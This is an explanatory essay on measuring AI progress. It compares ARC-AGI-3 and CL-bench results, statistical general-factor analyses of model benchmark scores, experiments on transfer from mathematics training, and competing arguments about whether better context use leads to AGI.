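A level might contain a small square, a wall and a coloured tile. The player presses one key and the square moves left, then presses another and the square stops at the wall. The square changes colour when it touches the tile, and a door of the same colour opens. The player has to form a theory of the game from a few such observations, test it, and use it to plan a route. Later levels build on what the player has already learned. The games do not rely on language or specialist knowledge. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a score of 62.7% does not mean that a system completed 62.7% of the games.

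People can solve every one of the games. The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness. A harness is the program that passes a model each new state of the game, sends back its moves and controls how much of the earlier play stays in its input. The foundation's standard harness works the same way for every company's models, but this one used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the context. The foundation compares March's 0.5% with 62.7%, the score from the standard harness, because part of the rise to 99.9% came from the software around the model. The model was the same in both September runs, so the better way of managing its record of the game added about 37 points.

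### Why the tests give such different pictures

The dates explain some of the contrast. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and solved 17.0% of CL-bench Life, so in the spring of 2026 it was the games that seemed out of reach. The 62.7% belongs to GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, while the best direct scores cited here for the two CL-bench tests belong to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. These scores therefore don't show that GPT-6 Astra can learn a new game but can't learn from a manual.

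The games also provide feedback that the documents do not. A player with a wrong theory about the coloured tile will soon make a move that does not work, and can then correct the theory. A model that misreads a clause in an invented law gets no such feedback, and it cannot see the rubrics. The procedures for checking and repairing answers use the model's own judgement instead. That judgement is a poor substitute, which may be why the final check added so little in Qi and colleagues' study.

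The two benchmarks also differ in what the system has to learn. An ARC-AGI-3 game may have only a handful of rules, built from ideas such as movement, obstacles and matching colours, but the player has to discover them. A CL-bench context states most of its rules outright, but there are many of them, some conflict with what the model learned in training, and a single answer may have to follow 20 of them at once. A person might be quick at one of these tasks and slow at the other.

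The scoring widens the gap. In a game, a player who wastes some moves gets a lower score, while on CL-bench an answer with one missing label gets zero. If researchers used the share of rubrics met as the headline figure, GPT-5.1 would score 76% on CL-bench and the test would look much closer to solved, but that figure would hide the fact that most of the answers contained an error.

A fairer comparison would give the same recent model both tests with the same harness, report the share of rubrics met alongside the solving rate, and include people who had the same time to study each context. It would also help to let the model correct its CL-bench answers after learning which rubrics it had failed. If its scores then rose as steeply as they have in the games, the lack of feedback would explain much of the gap; otherwise, the model would more likely be struggling to follow many new rules at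 once.

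## Do gains in one ability bring gains in others?

Gains in one ability sometimes bring gains in others, but less reliably than one would expect from test scores. Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and a single number can summarise much of the difference between models. But the same pattern would appear if developers improved each ability separately. Researchers who train a model in one domain and test it in others get mixed results. For example, training on mathematics has improved some unrelated abilities and damaged others, depending on the training method and the starting model.

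### Climbing trees and predicting text

Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that judging relevance leads to a regress, also doubted that small improvements add up to AI. He used Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the claim that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards AI since their first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing taller trees would bring the monkey nearer to the moon but would not help it build a rocket.

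In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists belief in a continuum from narrow to general intelligence as the first of four fallacies about AI. Her examples are descriptions of Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards something larger. She also argues that a machine that had learned something in the human sense could use it in different contexts, which the systems of the time often could not do. Mitchell shows that progress on narrow tasks can fail to add up to general intelligence, but not which kinds of progress fail in this way, and the systems she had in mind were much weaker than today's.

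The opposite intuition comes from the way language models learn. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that text on the internet records the results of many kinds of thinking, such as political argument, mathematical reasoning and the recall of historical facts, so a model that gets better at predicting this text gets better at modelling all of them. Following a proof helps a model predict the next line, and knowing what each person in a quarrel wants helps it predict a reply. By 2019 there was some evidence for this view, because larger models trained on internet text had improved at summarising, drawing inferences and judging the tone of a passage without separate training for each task. On this view the variety of the data matters a great deal, because practice on one kind of problem might teach only tricks for that problem, and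 no small set of tricks is enough to predict text about everything.

### The general factor in model scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general factor, g, lay behind all the scores. For language models, the idea is

score(i, j) = λ(j) × g(i) + e(i, j)

where i is a model and j is a test. All scores are on a standardised scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's level on the general factor is g(i). The test's loading, λ(j), is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The remainder, e(i, j), covers skills peculiar to the test and plain luck.

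If the remainders are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72. The share of a test's variance that the factor explains is the square of the test's loading, which is 81% for the first test and 64% for the second, or 72.5% on average. A claim that a general factor explains 66% of the variance refers to this kind of average.

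Researchers apply the method to language models by treating each model like a person who has taken a set of tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word), and concluded that language models' abilities "are not monolithic". Their sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted it poorly. The factors were also positively correlated, at 0.51 for reasoning and comprehension, so a weaker general factor could underlie them.

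Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor in a much larger sample. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They suggest the correlation is higher partly because tests for language models contain many questions, which reduces the effect of luck, and partly because their tests covered a narrower range than human intelligence tests do. The general factor fit the scores well only after they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They avoid calling the general factor intelligence because it may measure achievement, meaning what the models have been taught.

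*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. This method tends to give higher percentages than factor analysis because it also counts variation specific to single tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found one dominant dimension.

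| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first component, about 97% by three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

The number of factors depends on which tests and models researchers include and whether they analyse whole tests or single questions. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and describes three factors: quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. WinoGrande, the large collection of pronoun problems, belongs mainly to the common-sense factor, as does HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation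 of a scene.

Other studies also found that WinoGrande scores correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of everyday situations than with mathematics scores. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.95 between WinoGrande and HellaSwag, but only 0.47 between WinoGrande and one set of elementary mathematics questions. In Krakauer's data, the lowest of 28 correlations, 0.42, was between WinoGrande and a test of competition mathematics. These correlations are still positive, so models that are better at resolving pronouns tend to be better at mathematics too.

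Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind it. Each AI model has a capability and each test has a difficulty, both on the same scale, and a model's expected score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. The index can therefore compare two models released years apart, even if the older one took only tests that would be trivial for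 the newer one. The set of tests keeps changing, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven more had been added.

The index is built on the assumption that capability has a single dimension, so a rise in the index is not evidence that such a dimension exists. The intervals on the scale also depend on modelling choices. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that ten points at one place on the scale need not represent the same improvement as ten points at another, as with IQ.

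Epoch AI tested the assumption separately by comparing how 17 tests rank models. The median rank correlation (a measure of how similarly two tests order the models) was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. This small difference suggests that the models' ranking is much the same across subjects. However, Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the tests cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

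Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind an earlier version of the index, which combined 39 tests. The first component explained about half the variance, less than in the studies above. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak in vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name. One would expect this if a company's priorities shaped what its models were good at, and if gains in the skills it worked on did not fully carry over to others.

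### Why correlation does not show transfer

Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on a different one. A correlation across models shows only that models that are better at one task tend to be better at the other. For example, larger training runs might contain both more equations and more stories. If the mathematics score depended only on the equations and the pronoun score only on the stories, the two scores would rise together even though neither ability helped the other.

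| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of computing | 20 | 50 |
| 10 units | 40 | 60 |
| 100 units | 60 | 70 |
| 1,000 units | 80 | 80 |
| 100 units, then extra mathematics | 75 | 70 |

Across the first four models, the correlation between mathematics and pronoun scores is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all of the variance. Every two-point gain in mathematics comes with a one-point gain on pronouns. The last model gained 15 points in mathematics but none on pronouns, because its extra training contained no stories. If the earlier pattern had been due to transfer, the last model would have gained 7.5 points on pronouns.

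A weak correlation would not rule out transfer either. For example, practice in mathematics might help a little with pronouns, but if developers make room for equations in the training data by removing stories, the models best at mathematics could still be the worst at pronouns.

The confounding factor in the invented case also appears in real data. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the total calculation used in training. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size. Once the statistical model included size, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities better predicted scores on tests that had not been used to fit it.

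Model size is probably not the whole explanation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, which accounts for only about 29% of the variation if the relationship is linear. Part of the rest may come from the quantity and quality of the training data, which parameter counts leave out. Krakauer removed the general improvement over time from the scores of his 19 models, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. The factor therefore probably does not just separate old models from new ones. But one company may still spend more than another in the same month, so the remaining correlation does not establish transfer.

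Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do it all. Claude's pattern of strengths is slight evidence for the contingent world. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, although a company might buy such data even if it also improved other abilities.

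Psychologists similarly disagree about what produces the general factor in human test scores. It might come from one underlying capacity, from tests that draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes, or from abilities that help one another develop. Only the last would mean that gains in one ability bring gains in others. Correlations alone have not settled the question in more than a century of testing people, so they are unlikely to settle it for machines. But researchers can retrain a machine on one task and measure what else changes, which they could never do so freely with people.

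### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Most transfer experiments use one of two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked answers, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the methods directly by training copies of an untuned 14-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. They trained two copies by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers, one with long reasoning and one without, and a third by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. They then tested all the copies on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, medicine, programming and planning) and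 on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, no long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Each figure is the average of four test scores. For reinforcement learning on other reasoning, the paper prints 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0. Supervised fine-tuning with long reasoning improved mathematics almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but more than halved the average on tasks that need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved all three averages.

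Much of the gain on other reasoning comes from one planning test. The untrained model scored 10.7 on it, and all three trained models scored between 65 and 70. Mathematics training of any kind is unlikely to have taught that much about planning, so the untrained model may have known how to solve many of the problems but failed to answer in the required form. Without this test, supervised fine-tuning with long reasoning raised the average only from 36.6 to 37.5, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.2. The results therefore still support transfer from reinforcement learning, but less strongly than the table suggests.

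The planning test also distorts the team's "transferability index", which divides the relative gain in other domains by the relative gain in mathematics. On other reasoning, the model that improved least in mathematics has an index of 741.5 because its large gain in planning is divided by a small gain in mathematics. The model trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 79.6. The sign of the index is therefore more informative than its size. Huan and colleagues used the index to compare more than 20 publicly available models. They report that most models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer the improvement to other domains, and that models trained by reinforcement learning did better.

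Some of the apparent transfer in this experiment is retention, meaning that training did not destroy abilities the model already had. For example, reinforcement learning left the instruction-following score almost unchanged (70.0, up from 69.2), while both supervised versions fell to about 42. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less. It mainly affected words that connect steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so", while supervised fine-tuning also changed many words unrelated to the task. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it tends to change the model's other behaviour less than training it to imitate answers from another source.

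Later studies support the point about retention but make the advantage in transfer less certain. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a more balanced set of skills than supervised fine-tuning, but gains outside mathematics were limited. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, on the same mathematics problems with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. When the researchers added programming problems to Qwen3's training, it improved at programming but not at everything else. A result from one starting model may therefore not hold for another, which matters because many of these experiments use versions of Qwen.

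### Which skills carry over

Transfer also depends on the pair of domains and often works in only one direction. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped models solve puzzles but often made them worse at programming. Training on programming generally helped a model already tuned to follow instructions, but it could hurt an untuned model, which picked up the rigid format of the programming answers and failed to present other answers properly.

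Logic seems to benefit particularly little from training in other subjects. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model scored about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but only around 30% after training on mathematics or science. Puzzle scores also hardly rose unless the training included puzzles. The researchers suggest that the model's original training text contained few logic problems or puzzles. If so, transfer may depend on whether a model already has some grounding in the new domain. Practice in mathematics would then help with science because the model had already read a lot of science.

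*REASONING GYM* (2025) gives more support for transfer. Models that trained on games improved at algebra by 21.8%, and models that trained on logic improved by 13.3% on a group of tasks called cognition. The researchers kept the test domains out of the training material and ran each experiment three times. The models that trained on games did poorly at the games themselves, so skill at games is a doubtful explanation for their better algebra. Practice at working through problems and setting out answers may have contributed.

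#### Learning or bringing out what is already there

Reinforcement learning might teach a skill that works in several domains, or it might make a model use skills it already had but seldom applied. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides some evidence for the second possibility. The researchers independently varied the training questions and the source of the reward, which was either a program that checks answers or a second model that rates their quality. Training on ordinary chat requests with the rating model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. The gain in mathematics is therefore unlikely to have come mainly from learning new mathematics. Training with checked answers, however, soon stopped improving open-ended writing.

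*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) looked for the cause inside two models. The researchers identified internal features, which are recurring patterns of activity, that seemed responsible for improvement across tasks. They then checked these features on two tests not used in the search, one of logical reasoning and one of physical common sense. Switching the features off in the trained models lowered scores by 12 to 25 points, and strengthening them in the original models raised scores by 23 to 33 points. The questions were chosen because generalisation mattered for them, so the effect on whole tests would be smaller. Still, the experiment is good evidence that different tasks share some internal machinery, and that much of it was present before reinforcement learning began.

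This partly supports the idea that predicting varied text builds general skills. It also means that when narrow training suddenly improves a system in many domains, it may be bringing out abilities the system already had. More training of the same kind would not necessarily produce another such improvement.

#### Variety in the training material

Several experiments suggest that variety makes transfer more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trained robot-control models on different numbers of tasks. After training on a single task, a model often got worse at handling objects it had not seen in training. With more tasks, two of the training methods stopped causing such losses and instead improved performance on new objects and scenes. Practice with many objects helped most with new objects, and practice in many scenes helped most with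 new scenes, but only variety in objects raised performance above the starting level for both.

*Gym-V* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that work with pictures. The researchers trained models on one of six task categories at a time and added up the improvements across the categories, ignoring losses. Training on "cognition" tasks gained 33.1 points in total, while training on geometry gained 17.1 and lowered some other scores. Games with several turns showed less transfer. Practice at FrozenLake, in which the player crosses an icy grid without falling into a hole, lowered the score on the number game 2048 by 2.7. The researchers attribute such losses to a default strategy that works in one game but is wrong in another.

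In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that systems that carry out tasks over many steps performed better in unfamiliar domains when their training environments had more information to process and required more planning. Supervised training beforehand protected the abilities it covered but weakened transfer to those it left out. Letting the model reason step by step during training helped to preserve its wider abilities, even when this did not raise its score on the training tasks.

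There is less direct evidence about context. Training RoBERTa on pronoun problems also improved its performance on cause-and-effect problems, but the two tasks are fairly similar. Training a small vision-language model on misleading pictures lowered its overall performance. A more informative experiment would be to train a model to learn from unfamiliar rulebooks and then test it on mathematics, planning and pictures. It would need a control model given the same amount of training on ordinary requests, because chat training alone can improve performance in mathematics.

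### What would count as accumulation

Gains accumulate if what a model has already learned makes the next ability easier to acquire. Suppose a developer trains a model in ten equally hard domains, one after another. If each domain takes 10,000 practice problems to reach a score of 80%, the average across the ten domains will rise steadily, but the gains have not accumulated. If the tenth domain takes only 2,000 problems, the earlier learning has helped. The final scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing how much training each gain took.

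The model also has to keep its earlier abilities. If it learns programming but loses half of its skill at conversation, it has exchanged one ability for another. The pattern should also hold for different starting models, because Qwen3 and Gemma 3 responded very differently to the same problems. The robot experiment comes closest to showing accumulation, since training on more tasks improved performance on tasks the model had never practised, but it covers only objects and scenes in one simulated setting.

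#### Uneven ability

Models can have very uneven abilities even when there is a strong general factor, because the factor describes differences between models, not between one model's abilities. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. If every model scores zero on a test, there is no variation for a factor to explain, so the test cannot weaken the factor, however important the missing ability may be.

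Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns together. Besides analysing 156 models, they gave ten models three psychological tests of basic mental functions. In one, the player must find tokens hidden in boxes while avoiding boxes that can no longer contain one. People found this hard mainly because they had to remember their earlier moves, and they scored 0.98 out of 1 when given a record of those moves. The models always had such a record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Only 11 people took part, so the exact human average is uncertain, but the gap between people and the weakest models is very large.

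Scores on picture puzzles that require finding an abstract rule had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average score on standard tests, but a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Although the second figure comes from only six models, the difference suggests that a model's position on the general factor may be a poor predictor of an ability that the standard tests hardly cover.

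A low score can reflect one weak component, such as vision, rather than the lack of a general ability. On one version of the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 when the researchers added a description in words. The description contained no new information, so GPT-5 could keep track of the boxes but had trouble reading the pictures. Better vision might therefore raise its scores on many tasks, even if its reasoning stayed the same. Those gains would look like transfer of a general skill, although they came from improving a single component that several abilities rely on.

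How a model's abilities change over time is more informative than their levels at one date. If weak abilities catch up without training aimed at them, gains are spreading. If each ability improves only after developers collect data for it, the average can keep rising for as long as they can pay for more data, but earlier gains contribute little to later ones. Newer models do not always improve on every test. GPT-5.2, for example, solved fewer CL-bench tasks than GPT-5.1. Outsiders usually cannot tell which pattern produced a gain because companies seldom disclose what they trained a model on. Most of the controlled experiments use much smaller open models, and their results may not hold for the largest systems.

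## Is better use of context a route to AGI?

Better use of context is very likely necessary for AGI, because the right answer in many human tasks depends on context. Researchers disagree about whether it is enough. Some think a model that can learn a new task from a description is already general. Others think current models lack something they can't get from more text, such as an understanding of the physical world or a lasting memory. A few argue that no computer could ever cope with the open-ended contexts of human life. All of them now have the same result to interpret, OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

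### The claim that current systems are already general

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that people will one day regard that year's chatbots as the first true AGIs. They compare them with ENIAC, which dates from 1945 and is now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers are far faster and more reliable. The chatbots could discuss almost any topic, carry out many kinds of task and work in dozens of languages. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give particular weight to context learning. A chess program can do only what its designers had in mind, but a model that learns from its prompt has a range that extends "from anything observed in the training corpus to anything that can be described". They admit that the models make many mistakes, but think a system without any flaws, including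 those people have, would be a superintelligence.

Marcus (2023) replied within days, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, that such announcements were nothing new and still weren't true. Later tests support him about the models of that year. Hendrycks and his colleagues gave GPT-4 only 27% on their scale, and even GPT-5.1, released two years after the essay, fully solved fewer than a quarter of the CL-bench tasks. Unlike a chess program, a model can attempt any task that a person can describe, but it often does the task badly.

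Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego (2026) made the claim again about newer models in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argue that critics hold machines to a standard no person meets, since nobody is competent at everything. They would infer intelligence in machines as we infer it in other people, from behaviour. The philosophy blog Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

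They begin with evidence, reproduced on the website Conffab (2026), that judges in a Turing Test identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran the test, gave the judges five minutes per conversation and told the model to play a particular character. Without that instruction, it passed for human in only 36% of conversations. Levesque objected in 2012 that five-minute tests reward deception, and a score that depends so much on a persona is open to the same objection.

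Chen and colleagues are more persuasive when they criticise sceptics who respond to every success by predicting failure at the next task. They call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The charge is fair against anyone who never says what would change their mind, but several critics have said in advance what would change theirs.

#### Does predicting text require a model of the world?

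Agüera y Arcas also has a theory of why training on text should produce generality. According to an interview page from the Poggio Lab at MIT, his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. Language models would then be fully intelligent, not imitations of intelligence. In a well-known example from 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a detective about to name the murderer near the end of a novel. A reader who has followed the clues can best predict the next word.

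The example shows that understanding helps with prediction, but not that training will produce understanding. Training may instead produce a simpler method that predicts almost as well. Two experiments with small networks give mixed evidence on whether it does.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data didn't show the board, but the researchers could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had therefore built a model of the board and was using it.

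Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about two thirds, whereas a driver with an accurate mental map would have taken a detour.

Predicting text can produce a model of what the text describes, but good predictions do not guarantee that the model is accurate. Any errors in the model show up when the context changes in a way the training data did not cover.

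### The claim that language models do not understand the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. In Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that language models are very limited and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He gave his main evidence in a talk in Seoul on 12 October, covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, he said, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a job without being trained for it. LeCun concludes that machines can handle language easily but not the real world. He says predicting the next word works well in programming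 and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, while most of what happens in the world is much less so.

LeCun proposes world models, which predict what will happen if the system takes a given action. Suppose a camera films a ball rolling off a table in front of a tree. A program that predicts every pixel would have to guess how each leaf will move, which is infeasible. LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) turns each scene into a list of numbers and predicts the next scene's list instead of its pixels. Training can then favour lists that describe the ball and omit the leaves.

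LeCun also compares the data a language model trains on with the data a child receives through sight, according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese article *Bố già AI bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of some 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes, which is a large share of all public text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes per second, has received more data than that through sight alone, roughly 100 terabytes.

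The comparison is weaker than it looks. Successive moments of sight are nearly identical, so 100 terabytes of visual data may contain far less than 100 terabytes of information. Children born blind also develop general intelligence, so the brain does not need visual data to do so, though these children still learn by touching and moving things.

Chen and colleagues reply more directly that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, and a language model can say that a glass dropped on a tiled floor will probably shatter and a pillow will not. This shows that text conveys some physics, but it does not answer the point about driving. Knowing that wet roads are slippery is a small part of what a driver needs to predict a particular bend in a particular light, continuously and in time to steer.

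LeCun's examples show a gap in what machines can do now, but they don't show that language models can't close it, particularly as many now also train on pictures and sound. His own alternative is still far from general. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system of this kind, let a robot arm pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new rooms in 65 to 80% of attempts, which is impressive but covers very little of what people do. The gap also matters less under some definitions of general intelligence, such as Google DeepMind's grid, which counts only cognitive tasks, so a system could reach its upper levels without being able to drive.

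### The claim that the models are unreliable in unfamiliar circumstances

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's main objection has long been that AI systems are unreliable. He made this argument in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, around the time DeepMind released its Gato system in 2022. One of his examples is a Tesla on autopilot that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign until the driver intervened. The car's software could recognise people and stop signs in their usual places, but it failed when a person was carrying one. This is a failure to use context, and more photographs of ordinary stop signs would not have prevented it.

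Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. On the day OpenAI released Astra, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that he felt vindicated, because Astra seemed to build symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes while playing, in a compact shorthand of its own for where the objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. It also reports that when another research group's software let Astra run code, the model wrote a program for finding its way through one maze game, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols' movements.

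Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that neural networks can learn symbolic representations without anybody building them in. If Astra's notation came from training, as ARC Prize's description suggests, the same evidence supports both their argument and Marcus's claim that symbols are useful. OpenAI has not explained how the model works in enough detail to establish where the notation came from.

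Marcus calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". The best reply is that systems have been getting more reliable. But Marcus predicts that they will do well where a program can check the answer and poorly elsewhere, and OpenAI's own scores are at least compatible with that. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement, reports 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step office work. The announcement gives no human scores on AutomationBench, so the 41.4% doesn't show that Astra is worse than an office worker.

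### Context use as one part among several

Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, accepts that learning from context is essential but thinks an AGI needs more. The Decoder reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. An experiment with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the difference. Researchers built the road for the model by writing software by hand to help it play ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the model scored 97.1% on a game the software was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

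ARC Prize says the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning. Of these, only modelling resembles context learning as CL-bench measures it. A player also has to decide what to find out, as do people in many jobs. A doctor, for example, has to know which tests to order as well as how to interpret the results.

Other researchers name memory as the missing part. Hendrycks and his colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, and they regard very long inputs as a way of hiding the problem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in a 2025 essay about why he did not expect AGI soon. He asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played. Nobody will learn to play this way, however good the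 instructions become, and Patel thinks people who use language models at work are in the teacher's position.

OpenAI has responded by improving the notes. In Codex, its programming tool, Astra can keep notes when its input fills up and search the earlier material for details that the notes omit. An assistant that wrote 2,000 tokens of notes on each of 250 working days would have 500,000 tokens after a year. OpenAI reports scores of 96 to 100% on a test of finding the right passage among eight similar ones in inputs of about that length, so finding a lesson is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The main obstacle may be applying the lesson, since in most of the failed answers on CL-bench Life the model misused the material instead of overlooking it. Some skills are also hard to write down, as the saxophone example suggests.

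Of the positions so far, this one fits the evidence on context best, because it explains both the rapid gains and the uneven results. Its weakness is that its supporters disagree about what the parts are. Critics who added a new part whenever a system acquired the previous one would be making the mistake that Chen and colleagues describe.

### Arguments that no machine could do it

LeCun and Marcus both think that people could build an AGI by some other method. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny this in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They have two main premises:

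1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer.

They define a complex system as one whose parts and interactions can change, and which behaves differently in different contexts. In an earlier paper, *There Is No General AI* (2019), they applied the idea to conversation. They argued that any AGI would have to converse as people do, but that each remark can change the situation and so change what the next remark means. Future conversations therefore don't follow the same pattern as past ones, and no collection of past conversations is an adequate sample for training. They concluded that machine learning could not be extended to human dialogue in general, though it might succeed in very restricted settings.

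As a prediction of what machines could do, this now looks too pessimistic. Current models hold conversations on almost any subject, which is not a restricted setting. They also learn from invented laws and games that cannot have been in their training data, so they can handle some contexts that differ from past examples. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that this still falls short of mastery, and there is some evidence for that, since the best model fully solved only 19.3% of the tasks on CL-bench Life, which includes group conversations. But they argued that success is impossible, and if they were right, one would not expect partial success that grows over time.

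People are also a problem for the argument, because they too learn to converse from a finite number of past conversations. They cannot predict where a conversation will go, but they manage by responding sensibly and asking when they do not understand. A machine would not need an exact model of the other speaker to do the same. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a brain does not work by running a mathematical model, but then their argument depends on a difference between brains and computers and very little on the openness of context.

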